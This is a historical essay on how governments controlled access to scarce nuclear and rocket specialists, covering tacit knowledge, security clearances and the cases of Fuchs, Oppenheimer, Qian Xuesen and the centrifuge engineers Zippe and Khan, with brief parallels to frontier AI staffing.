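# Controlling access to scarce specialists in dangerous technologies, from the atomic bomb to frontier AI

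## Why some technologies depend on a few people, and the ways to control access to them

Nuclear weapons, lethal pathogens and the most capable AI models are hard to build partly because few people know how. These people are *scarce specialists*, whose skills a project needs and cannot replace quickly. A state or company that lacks them can hire them, send its own staff to learn from them, or spend years working out the same skills by trial and error. Since the 1940s, governments and employers have tried to block the quicker routes by controlling the specialists. They have checked scientists' backgrounds, forbidden them to travel, paid them to stay at home and, in a few cases, killed them.

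A government might have the drawings of an atomic bomb, the uranium and the money, but nobody who has ever built one. If other countries keep it from hiring, meeting or learning from anyone who has, will it fail or just take longer? The same question applies to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them.

### What documents leave out

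Explicit knowledge can be put into words, equations or diagrams, so a thief can steal it by copying documents. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by practice and from one another, and that documents do not fully convey. Riding a bicycle is the usual example. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, summed it up in the remark that "we can know more than we can tell", which Dennis takes as a starting point in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. In the 1930s, physicists at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, their machine for smashing atoms, yet groups elsewhere often could not build one until somebody from Berkeley joined them.

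Iran's engineers had the same problem with centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium. They had the materials and plenty of information, but *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) recounts that many of their machines went out of balance and disintegrated. The engineers eventually found that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands. At 60,000 revolutions a minute or more, a trace of sweat is enough to wreck the rotor. They lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks before they discovered this.

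Once someone has noticed the problem, the remedy can be written down in a few lines. Tacit knowledge becomes explicit more often than the reverse. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the standard method for copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician who had the knack for it. Later, manufacturers built the skill into a machine that anyone with modest training could run.

### Could the bomb be uninvented?

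MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons could, in a qualified sense, be uninvented. The physics would survive in textbooks, but skill is lost when nobody practises it. If weapons design stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, and the last designers died without training successors, anyone who wanted a bomb would have to reinvent it.

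Part of their evidence, reprinted with light editing in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), is that the first bomb-makers badly underestimated the job. By early 1943 American physicists had essentially worked out the idea of the bomb. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to bother joining the new laboratory at Los Alamos, because the rest would be easy once the plutonium arrived. Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the laboratory, thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000. Much of the difficulty had been practical, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and learning to shape a metal that nobody had handled in quantity before.

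MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted that the programs left out important physics, and they counted a prediction as pretty good if a test explosion came within 25 per cent of it. They relied on judgement where the programs fell short, and older designers taught it to younger ones by working beside them. One designer had tried to write this knowledge down in a classified textbook and given up. A newcomer with a suitable physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers, down from a peak of eighty around 1976; another counted about seventy.

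In 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, gave the Soviets a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb. Even with this information and Stalin's full backing, the Soviet team took four years to reproduce the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. When the team's leader, Yuli Khariton, requested seventy people, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number.

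Britain had experienced people as well as the design, but it still had to do most of the work of building a bomb. More than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a working manual from memory. Even so, the British bomb took five years, and the builders changed the design along the way. Money was short and other departments were slow to release skilled staff, but the returning scientists' knowledge was also patchy, since no one had worked on every part of the bomb. For example, they knew some tricks for handling plutonium, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode.

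The comparison of dates is weaker evidence than it looks. Each of these countries had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium as well as design a weapon, so nobody can say how long the design alone would have taken, as MacKenzie and Spinardi concede. Many of the designers also had a motive to emphasise judgement that can't be written down, because they opposed a ban on nuclear testing and this argument supported their case, though colleagues who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement. The first tests of the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China also all seem to have worked, which is some evidence against the theory.

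Dennis relies on the example of Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, whose first two bombs fizzled in 1953 even though it had access to all the Los Alamos documents. This is weak evidence that documents are not enough, because Livermore was not trying to copy a Los Alamos weapon. It had deliberately chosen a different design with an untried material, and experienced people can fail with such designs too.

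A team can also work around the missing skill. A later team knows that the task is possible, which the first did not, and it can draw on experience from civilian reactors or from the makers of armour-piercing explosives. It may also settle for a crude device. Mackenzie and Spinardi conceded in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, that people willing to take short cuts might build one reasonably quickly.

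The sociologist Benjamin Sims raises a different objection, that MacKenzie and Spinardi credit designers with skill that was spread across many technical trades. Their own material supports him to a fair extent. Machinists, explosives casters and the British production workers who assembled detonation circuits all had techniques that no drawing contained, and Dennis makes the same point about the people who machined and assembled American weapons. This spread of skill both helps and hinders attempts to control access. A rival who recruits one designer gets only a fraction of what it needs, but a government that guards its fifty designers leaves many more useful people unguarded.

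The political scientist Alexander Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, divides the spread of a weapon into four stages. In diffusion, new users gain access to a technology. In adoption they put it into production, in integration they rebuild their existing systems around it, and in stabilisation other states act to contain or reverse the spread. Tacit knowledge matters most at adoption. A state can obtain a blueprint quickly, but it may not know the reasons for the materials and tolerances, or have the industry that the designers assumed. American officials said that China gave Pakistan a proven bomb design, and that Pakistan still needed several years to master it.

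Such states tend to rely on whoever will help them. Montgomery (2005), in *Ringing in Proliferation*, therefore recommended concentrating diplomatic pressure on the few countries that supply the rest. Dennis calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" and not a show stopper. That seems about right, so outsiders can expect controls on people only to delay a determined and well-funded state.

### Three conditions for control

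Even that limited aim can be achieved only if the essential specialists are few, the authority can identify them, and others cannot learn their skills quickly.

The number of specialists matters because a government can watch fifty people closely but not fifty thousand. For nuclear weapons, that number depends on which trades one counts. For frontier AI, researchers and officials still disagree about how many people are hard to replace.

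Important specialists are hard to identify early because they may still be students, who would not appear on a list of known bomb designers. Carrigan found that states which built nuclear weapons, or came close, almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. They sent their own young scientists abroad to train, often under civilian energy programmes, and brought them home. Five South African laboratory heads had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. After the Cold War, Western governments worried about weapons scientists leaving Russia and paid little attention to those arriving, even though by 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites.

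Knowledge that can be written down, such as a weapon's design, does little to slow newcomers. In the secret Nth Country Experiment, described in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to produce a credible design using only unclassified sources, and they did. Learning to manufacture often takes longer. *Examining intangible controls* (Stewart, 2016) describes Chinese companies that wanted to make high-grade carbon fibre, which has military uses. They bought equipment, took over foreign firms and hired consultants, but after heavy spending they could still make only the common industrial grades in quantity. Other skills take less time to learn, and small teams have built simple uranium centrifuges in about two years.

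### Six kinds of control

An *insider* is anyone with authorised access who could misuse it. Authorities fear that a specialist may leak secrets, sabotage the work, leave for another country or employer, or be recruited by a rival, which need not involve relocating. Most controls target one or two of these harms and do little about the others.

| Control | What the authority does | What it is meant to prevent |
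|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Checks a person's background, contacts and conduct before or during access to sensitive work. A *security clearance* is a government's formal decision that someone may see secrets up to a given level. | Leaks and sabotage, by keeping likely offenders out |
| Compartmentalisation | Divides a project so that each person learns only what their own task requires | Large leaks; it also makes each person less useful to a recruiter |
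| Continuing review | Repeats medical, psychological and behavioural checks on people who already have access, as in a *personnel reliability programme*. A *two-person rule* adds a second authorised person at critical tasks. | Sabotage, theft and leaks by people who were sound when they joined |
| Limits on travel and employment | Stops a specialist from leaving the country (an *exit ban*), or from working for or teaching certain people | Departure and recruitment |
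| Payment to stay | Offers money or work that makes a rival's offer less tempting. *Redirection* means paying weapons specialists to do civilian work. | Departure and recruitment |
| Force | Arrests, abducts or kills the specialist | Further work for a rival; it may also frighten off recruits |

Employers continue to review specialists after hiring them because a good record at hiring doesn't guarantee that someone will remain trustworthy. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes an insider who set off explosives on the steel lid of a reactor's pressure vessel, apparently to send management a message. Bunn and Sagan found that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

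Limits on employment extend to teaching, because people pass on tacit knowledge by teaching. Under American law, releasing controlled technology to a *foreign person* (broadly, someone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee) inside the United States counts as a *deemed export* to that person's country. Stewart notes that other states have hesitated to copy the rule because of the paperwork. Britain instead vets foreign applicants for certain postgraduate courses. Such vetting is meant to prevent cases like that of the Iraqi scientist whom the press called "Dr Germ", who studied in Britain before going home to work on biological weapons.

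Compartmentalisation has a drawback that is not listed in the table. If people acquire judgement by working beside those who have it, separating teams slows down a programme's own apprentices as well as spies. The British scientists who returned from Los Alamos had gaps in their knowledge of crucibles, which suggests how partial exposure can limit a person's usefulness at home as much as abroad.

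### Two ways to be wrong

Whoever runs these controls can trust someone who goes on to do harm, or exclude someone who never would have. Stricter rules usually reduce the first error but increase the second, and because harmful insiders are rare, many harmless people may be excluded for each harmful one. Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 people, two of whom would leak, and its vetting catches half of all leakers but wrongly flags 3 per cent of everyone else. It will remove one of the two leakers and about thirty harmless colleagues.

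Scarcity makes it attractive to control access to specialists, but it also makes wrongly excluding one more damaging, because a laboratory that needs ten years to train a designer cannot hire a replacement as easily as an ordinary employer can. The excluded person still has the skill, and now has a grievance and a reason to look for work elsewhere, so a measure meant to prevent leaks can cause a specialist to leave.

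Officials are also more likely to learn that they trusted a spy than that they excluded a loyal person. Spies sometimes confess, and defectors name others, but hardly anyone can prove that a person who lost a clearance would have stayed loyal. An official who expects blame for leaks therefore has good reason to turn too many people away.

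## American clearances from the atomic bomb project to 1955: Fuchs, Oppenheimer and Qian Xuesen

The American system for clearing scientists for secret work took shape in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Over the next decade, officials trusted Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who was spying for the Soviet Union, revoked the clearance of Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory, and detained and then released Qian Xuesen, a rocket engineer who went on to lead China's missile programme. The suspicion against all three began with alleged ties to Communists in the 1930s.

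### Guarding the scientists

Physicists tried to keep fission secret before the government did. In 1939, refugee scientists in the United States asked their colleagues to stop publishing on the subject. The colleagues declined at first, but after war broke out in Europe, a committee of the National Research Council persuaded most of them to hold back sensitive papers, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*.

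In February 1942 the Navy refused to clear Arthur Compton, one of the leading scientists working on fission, because he had signed petitions that it considered too radical. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's uranium research, overruled the Navy. According to *Documents from Restricted Data*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein, Bush reasoned that the subject could not be kept wholly secret because the press was already speculating about fission. He also thought that a doubtful physicist, whom a clearance check would normally keep out, might talk less if he worked on the project under observation and an oath of secrecy. Bush even thought that if a practical result came near, the government should take in and control "practically every physicist in the country" who knew the field.

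The Army took over later that year and put General Leslie Groves in charge. His security staff eventually ran eleven branch offices. They checked the backgrounds of new employees, looking harder at scientists who had recently come from Axis-controlled countries. They also followed suspects while posing as hotel clerks, electricians or gamblers, and supplied bodyguards for Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and other leading scientists. One team secretly following the physicist Niels Bohr and his son had to save them from a car because neither was paying attention to the traffic.

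Every worker signed a pledge of silence, according to the Nuclear Museum. At Los Alamos, Army censors read all private mail from December 1943, and residents could leave the area only in emergencies until the autumn of 1944. Groves later claimed in his memoir that the scientists themselves had asked for the censorship, as McClenahan reports in *Mail Censorship … A (Mostly) Serious Business In Los Alamos*.

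Groves considered compartmentalisation the heart of security. His staff split up factory blueprints so that no one could see the whole, and forbade suppliers to make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place. Workers at one uranium plant received a plausible but false account of what they were making. A written agreement of June 1943 listed what information the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories could share with each other and named the people who could share it.

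These measures mostly caught careless people. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) takes its count of leak investigations from the project's official history, and only about a hundred of the security staff's cases involved espionage. When agents found employees of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley passing information to the Soviet consulate, the laboratory dismissed them, and the Army drafted those it could and posted them where it could watch them. Dismissed employees still knew what they had learned, and some might still have documents. A reserve officer dismissed from the Chicago laboratory arrived at his new posting in northern Canada with secret papers in his baggage. Officials confiscated the papers and moved him to the Pacific.

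### What open discussion gained and exposed

Groves at first wanted the scientists at Los Alamos to join the Army. Oppenheimer did not much mind, but many of the people he was trying to recruit did, and Groves backed down. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes the bargain that followed, in which Oppenheimer accepted tight controls between the laboratory and the outside world but insisted on free communication within it.

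Rules that Oppenheimer issued in June 1943 let anyone see a secret document if it would help them work better. The rules didn't restrict conversation, though he urged people to think before they spoke. The laboratory also began a weekly colloquium, where staff heard about problems outside their own groups. Groves complained that it covered too much of the project. Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale, and they agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of the other sites' production schedules, which Los Alamos badly needed to know.

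Complaints about the stricter rules elsewhere give some idea of how much time this openness saved, though nobody can measure it. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, saying that the project's security policy was like working with "three hands tied behind your back". Leo Szilard, who worked at Chicago, told Congress after the war that compartmentalisation had delayed the recognition that enough uranium-235 could be produced for bombs, and that the country could otherwise have had the material eighteen months earlier. His figure is a guess, and he was one of the policy's fiercest critics. British visitors in 1942 also thought the rules made efficient work impossible, but they too had a grievance, because the Americans were using the policy as an excuse to withhold information from them. Groves, however, believed the rules made people more efficient by keeping them to their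 own jobs.

The openness also exposed the laboratory's work to Klaus Fuchs. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, concluded that Los Alamos had withheld nothing from him. Because Fuchs worked on the bomb itself, he would have learned a great deal even without the colloquium, under any rules that let him do his job. Before Los Alamos, he had been one of three Britons with full access to work in New York on gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium.

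Compartmentalisation limited how many people could do similar damage, but those who still could were the scientists who most needed to talk to one another. The committee estimated that about 200,000 people had worked on the American, British and Canadian projects, and that only a few hundred of them could have given the Soviets sweeping information of vital importance.

### Groves overrules his security officers

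Oppenheimer would have failed an ordinary security check. In the 1930s he had regularly given money to causes that Communists supported, and his wife, brother and sister-in-law had all been party members, though he never joined, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's account. Oppenheimer had only an interim clearance when Groves chose him to direct Los Alamos.

In June 1943 Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer investigating the leaks at Berkeley, reported that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party". Pash suggested replacing him, or training a deputy who could take over. But he preferred to keep Oppenheimer, warn him that the government knew about his past, and give him two bodyguards who would also watch him. Pash thought Oppenheimer cared enough about his reputation to cooperate.

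Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance in July, regardless of what the security officers knew about him, because he was "absolutely essential to the project". Four years later, Groves admitted that no agency responsible only for security would have agreed. He could decide otherwise because he was responsible for building the bomb as well as protecting its secrets, so he would have faced the consequences of losing Oppenheimer as well as the blame for a leak.

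That August, Oppenheimer told Pash that someone had been offering to carry information from Berkeley scientists to the Soviets. He refused to name the man until Groves ordered him to. It was his friend Haakon Chevalier, who taught French literature at Berkeley. The university dismissed Chevalier, although he probably never passed on anything secret. Groves kept Oppenheimer in his post.

### How two governments trusted Fuchs

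Fuchs had joined the German Communist Party before he fled to Britain in 1933. The British interned him early in the war as an enemy national, then released him, and in 1941 he joined their bomb project. *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) recounts that he received clearance despite the concerns of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, after the physicist Rudolf Peierls vouched for him. British officials knew that the Gestapo had listed Fuchs as a Communist, but they could not check whether this was true. By late 1941 he had offered his services to Soviet intelligence, according to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*.

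When Britain sent Fuchs to the United States in 1943, the Americans did not investigate him. The FBI file on the case shows that the British mission had assured Groves that all its members were cleared, and that his staff never asked for a check. The FBI could not begin one on its own initiative, because it had agreed that April to leave the bomb project to the Army. The congressional committee later explained that Britain was a sovereign ally, that the work was urgent, and that much of the security effort was aimed at Germany and Japan. An American check might not have found much, since Fuchs had spent most of his life in Germany, where nobody could make inquiries.

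The United States continued to rely on British clearances after the war. By the time Fuchs visited again in November 1947, a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, had taken over the atomic program from the Army. A new law provided for FBI investigations of people with access to atomic secrets, but the Commission cleared Fuchs by letter without requesting an investigation. Its general manager explained in 1950 that it accepted British and Canadian clearances, just as those countries accepted American ones.

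British officials had meanwhile become suspicious of Fuchs, by then a senior scientist at Harwell, the British atomic research centre. In early 1947 MI5 watched him for several months but found nothing, because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts. The following year Harwell kept Fuchs but dismissed three junior researchers for their Communist connections.

Codebreakers finally exposed Fuchs through a project called Venona, in which they read wartime Soviet messages that described a spy in the British mission. In August 1949 the FBI obtained a document by K. Fuchs that matched one the spy had handed over five years earlier. MI5 tapped his telephone and opened his mail, but again found nothing. It could not use the decoded messages in court without revealing that it had them, so a skilled interrogator, William Skardon, spent months winning Fuchs's confidence. Fuchs confessed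 in January 1950 and received fourteen years in prison. Britain's National Archives describes the confession as the sole basis for his conviction.

Without such a confession, even a known spy could go free. Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, was 19 when he decided to give the Soviets secrets. The FBI had a good idea of what he had done by the 1950s, but he had used a different courier from the other spies. The evidence was too thin for a trial, and he was never charged (Wellerstein 2015, *Why spy?*). David Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos, handed over sketches of bomb parts and pleaded guilty after the courier he shared with Fuchs identified him. Wellerstein notes that Groves's security forces tapped telephones and read mail but did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos.

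Fuchs's exposure also harmed colleagues who had done nothing wrong. MI5 intercepted the communications of several atomic scientists on the day the news broke. It had already watched Peierls, who was the other main suspect for a time in 1949. Britain introduced positive vetting, which meant actively investigating a person's background instead of only checking existing files for adverse reports. Kassimeris and Price found that the stricter rules kept some scientists out of secret work and that suspicion damaged the reputations of others.

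### How much time did the spying save?

Besides the plutonium bomb design, Fuchs gave the Soviets the theory of gaseous diffusion and early ideas about the hydrogen bomb. Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs's spying had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a newspaper report of the time, also gives Dean's estimate that only about 150 Americans knew how to make the weapon. The congressional committee estimated that Fuchs and three others had together saved the Soviets eighteen months or more. The others were Greenglass, the British physicist Allan Nunn May, and Bruno Pontecorvo, who had fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, though nobody had proved he was a spy.

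The committee reached its figure by estimating how much faster the American project would have gone with the same information early in the war. The comparison is reasonable, but it assumes that both countries faced the same obstacles. David Holloway, the leading historian of the Soviet bomb, has given a looser range of months or even years, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). He said in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that the Soviet Union had strong physicists who would have succeeded without spies, though more slowly.

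The Soviets' main difficulty was getting material. In August 1945 they did not know where their uranium would come from. Holloway recounts that Soviet scientists found a hundred tons of uranium oxide in a German town, and that Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, estimated it saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb by 1947. The programme missed that date by two years, partly because its first plutonium reactor had to shut down for a year. Having the design of the finished weapon could do little about that delay.

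The gaseous diffusion secrets probably did not speed up the first Soviet test, though they alarmed Congress as much as the bomb design did. The bomb tested in 1949 used plutonium, and the Soviets had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. The design information saved more time, because the Soviets learned from it about a property of plutonium that they had no samples to measure, and could choose a design that they knew worked. Wellerstein doubts that anyone can say how much time was saved, because the Soviets did not fully trust the stolen material and repeated the work themselves. A year or so seems plausible for the design, but estimates near the upper end of the range depend on shortcuts in producing plutonium and enriched uranium, where the Soviets had to solve most of the problems on their own.

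The Soviets also valued their sources according to how well each understood the work. An official asked Greenglass, who was not a scientist, for a mathematical formula connected with the explosives, and he could not supply it. When the courier later proposed visiting him again, the courier's superior thought it was not worth the trouble. After the war the Soviets suggested that Greenglass study science.

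### Restricted Data

Congress gave the Army's improvised system a basis in law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate power. Restricted Data is often called "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists until the government releases it, whereas most other government secrets become secret when an official classifies them.

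The definition applies regardless of who had the idea or where they work. Read literally, it would make a new bomb design secret even if a professor with no clearance worked it out at home, and the professor would have no right to share it. Courts have never settled whether the Constitution allows this. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, although its author had no access to secret documents. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material.

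The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the rule, named weapon design explicitly, and let private companies own reactors. As a result, a system designed for a government monopoly covered more people who did not work for the government. Proposals for clearances in AI companies face the same difficulty.

The 1946 Act required the FBI to investigate the character, associations and loyalty of anyone who was to have access to Restricted Data. Nuclear scientists therefore needed a clearance to practise much of their profession. People who had held wartime access could keep it until the FBI reported, which is how Oppenheimer kept his clearance when the Commission took over.

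### What changed between 1943 and 1954

The Commission reviewed Oppenheimer's FBI file in 1947 and let his clearance stand. In November 1953 William Borden, who had until recently directed the staff of the congressional committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was more probably than not a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets. Kenneth Nichols, the Commission's general manager, sent the letter setting out the charges. He had been one of Groves's senior officers when Oppenheimer was running Los Alamos.

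A board of three held hearings in the spring of 1954. It found that Oppenheimer was loyal and had been discreet with secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. In June the Commission upheld the result by four votes to one, a day before his consulting contract expired. Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, voted with the majority. He had also been a commissioner in 1947, when the Commission had most of the same information and did not object to Oppenheimer's clearance.

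Most of the charges concerned Communist friends, relatives and donations that Pash had reported in 1943. The Chevalier affair was also old, although Oppenheimer damaged himself at the hearing by admitting he had invented much of the story he told Pash. The main new charge was that in 1949 he had opposed a rapid effort to build the hydrogen bomb and had then shown too little enthusiasm for it. This made his advice to the government part of the case against him.

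The legal test had changed too. In 1943 Groves weighed the risk against Oppenheimer's value to the bomb. The 1946 Act required investigators to look at character, associations and loyalty, and did not mention how badly the project needed the person. Groves testified in 1954 that he still thought Oppenheimer loyal but would not clear him under his reading of the Act.

The government now needed Oppenheimer less. The country had two weapons laboratories and had already exploded a hydrogen bomb without his leadership, so losing him as a consultant would delay nothing important. The Commission could do without him, but that did not require a formal finding against him. If it no longer wanted his advice, it could have stopped asking for it and let his contract run out, as the physicist Isidor Rabi pointed out to the board. The formal finding also served a political purpose, because Strauss and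 others wanted to end Oppenheimer's influence over nuclear policy.

By 1954 the Soviet Union, an ally in 1943, was the main enemy, and Fuchs had shown that a respected physicist with a Communist past could be a Soviet spy. Four days after Fuchs signed his confession, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) concludes that the case definitely influenced the directive that followed. An official who cleared someone with Oppenheimer's record would have had to explain why that person was not another Fuchs.

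In December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, voided the 1954 decision to revoke Oppenheimer's clearance. She found that the Commission had followed a flawed process and broken its own rules. The Commission's lawyer had used secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see, and the FBI had listened in on his conversations with them. Oppenheimer had died in 1967 without getting his clearance back.

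### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen came to the United States from China as a student in 1935. At the California Institute of Technology he joined the small group of rocket enthusiasts whose work led to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He held a clearance during the war, and in 1945 the Army sent him to Germany to question captured rocket scientists. By 1949 he was one of the country's leading experts on jets and rockets.

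In June 1950 FBI agents asked Qian about gatherings he had attended in Pasadena in the late 1930s, which they believed were meetings of a Communist Party unit. He said he had never been a member. The military withdrew his clearance, and since most of his field was secret, he could no longer do much of his work. He decided to return to China, now under Communist rule.

The government then tried to keep Qian in the country. Dan Kimball, the under secretary of the Navy, warned that Qian knew too much to be allowed to leave. Customs officers seized his papers, and immigration officers held him for about two weeks. In 1951 the immigration service ruled that he was a former Communist and should be deported, but another order barred him from leaving. For about five years he taught at Caltech, reported regularly to the authorities and could not travel freely. He left in September 1955, after American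 and Chinese diplomats in Geneva negotiated over the citizens each country was holding.

The delay was meant to let Qian's secret knowledge go out of date, and much of it probably did. But he could still teach, judge designs and organise research, and China had very few people who could do that for rockets. In 1956 he became the first head of China's new missile research institute. China flew its own copy of a Soviet missile in 1960 and a longer-range missile of its own design in 1964, and in 1966 it launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead.

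China would very probably have built missiles without Qian, since its leaders were determined to have them, but he may well have saved it several years. As with Fuchs, nobody can separate his contribution from other people's. Popular accounts often credit Qian with giving China its missiles, and Kimball later called the treatment of him the stupidest thing the United States had ever done. The main argument for a smaller role is that the Soviet Union supplied working missiles, drawings and advisers in the late 1950s, so the engineers at the new institute began by copying a rocket that already flew. Qian had also not designed a large ballistic missile in America, and hundreds of other engineers built the Chinese ones. But after the Soviet advisers left in 1960, someone had to teach the group to design missiles itself. Qian had planned the programme and trained many of its staff, and he had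 the authority to settle technical disputes.

### The two errors compared

In 1943, officials knew that both Fuchs and Oppenheimer had been involved with Communists. A rule based on political associations that was strict enough to exclude Fuchs would therefore also have excluded Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. Stricter vetting would have been worthwhile only if someone else could have done Oppenheimer's job about as well, and Groves thought nobody could.

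Their conduct at work was also a poor guide. The congressional committee found that Fuchs was known for scrupulously obeying security rules, and that his arrest astonished those who knew him. Oppenheimer broke rules and misled a security officer. Anyone judging the two by their behaviour would have thought Oppenheimer more likely to be a spy. Officials later hoped that the polygraph would reveal what files and conduct had not, but it also has serious limits.

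Trusting Fuchs was the more harmful of the two mistakes, but it is not clear how much better anyone could have done in 1943. The best opportunity to catch him came in 1947, when the war was over, the Americans could do without him, and the Commission had a law that provided for a check. By 1949 the FBI had a captured German list of Communists and suspected agents that included his name. A request in 1947 might have led someone to that list. Requiring allies to send the evidence behind a clearance, not just the result, would have caught the mistake without excluding anyone because of their friends. The FBI suggested such a change in March 1950, after Fuchs had gone to prison.

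The United States lost little technical skill when it shut out Oppenheimer, but it showed other scientists that unwelcome advice could end up in their security files. When it shut out Qian, it lost a specialist whom China badly needed. Withdrawing his clearance took away much of his reason to stay, though it did not force him to work for China. Officials decided on his clearance, detention and departure separately, each time choosing what looked safest. If they had considered in 1950 where he would work next, they might have found him unclassified research worth staying for. That would have been less risky than giving him secrets or sending him to China.

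## Uranium centrifuge engineers: Gernot Zippe and A. Q. Khan

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium, meaning it raises the share of the rare form that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The same kind of machine can make fuel for power stations or, with further enrichment, material for a bomb. A small plant needs so little space and electricity that a state can hide it. Centrifuges have become the world's main method of enrichment, according to Wood, Glaser and Kemp's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*.

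Two engineers did much to spread the uranium centrifuge. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian, helped develop it as a captive in the Soviet Union and then rebuilt it in the United States. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, learned about later European models while working in the Netherlands, went home to build them, and later supplied three other countries. Each man left a country whose government had reason to worry about what he knew.

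### The Soviet waiting period

In 1945 the Soviet Union began taking German and Austrian specialists east to work on its atomic programme. Many went to institutes near Sukhumi, on the Black Sea, where they studied ways of enriching uranium, far from the laboratory that was designing the bomb. Zippe, a prisoner of war, joined a group there under the German physicist Max Steenbeck.

Oleynikov (2000) recalls in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* that Americans in the 1950s tended to credit a few captured Germans with whatever the Soviets achieved. The Moscow Times' *German Role in Developing Soviet Nuclear Program Revealed in Newly Released Documents* (2019) reports that Oleynikov, who worked at a Russian weapons centre, concluded that the Soviets could have built the bomb without the Germans but built it sooner with their help. In an assessment released by the National Security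 Archive, a research group in Washington, CIA analysts ranked the Germans' work on producing uranium first in importance and their work on gaseous diffusion second.

The Soviets let these people go in stages. In the autumn of 1952 they took all the Germans at Sukhumi off classified work and let them publish papers for the first time. The first group went home in March 1955, after what the CIA called a "cooling off" period of about two and a half years. All but Steenbeck and a few others had followed by the end of that year. Zippe left in 1956.

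A delay like this makes sense when a specialist's most valuable knowledge soon goes out of date. After two or three years away from secret work, he no longer knows how much uranium the plants produce or which problems the engineers have just solved. The Soviets could expect foreign governments to ask about such things, and Western intelligence did question returning scientists, in interviews code-named DRAGON. The Soviets also lost little by waiting, assuming their own people had by then learned what the Germans could teach. American officials had similarly hoped that Qian Xuesen's knowledge would become outdated when they kept him from leaving for five years.

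Skill goes out of date more slowly than news, and only if people elsewhere overtake it. Nobody in the West had overtaken the Soviet centrifuge work by early 1957, when the US Atomic Energy Commission brought Zippe to Washington and heard his full account of it. According to the National Security Archive, the machine he described ran reliably and was far simpler than anything American or German engineers were developing. In 1958 the Commission hired him to reproduce it at the University of Virginia, where he worked from memory because the Soviets had not let him take his notes. By 1960 his small laboratory had done well enough for the Commission to pay Union Carbide to develop the design further.

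The Soviet Union probably lost little by this. The United States already enriched uranium in quantity by gaseous diffusion, in plants that only a rich country could afford. A cheap, simple machine mattered more to countries that had no way to enrich uranium, and the US government was worried about those countries.

### Washington asks its allies for secrecy

American officials had tried to stop centrifuges from spreading before they met Zippe. In 1954 they opposed a Brazilian attempt to buy some from West Germany, as Burr recounts in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*. Zippe's success made this more urgent. In December 1959, C. L. Marshall, the Commission's director of classification, argued that the design had to be kept secret because it could let an unfriendly nation enrich uranium with little energy.

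According to Burr's *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology*, John McCone, the Commission's chairman, knew that secrecy might fail but thought it "worth trying". In 1960 the Americans reached an understanding with the British, West Germans and Dutch to classify the technology. Kleemans, a historian of nuclear secrecy, notes that the Dutch and the Norwegians had been asking the Americans for secret information in 1946, whereas by 1960 the Americans were asking Europeans to keep their own work secret.

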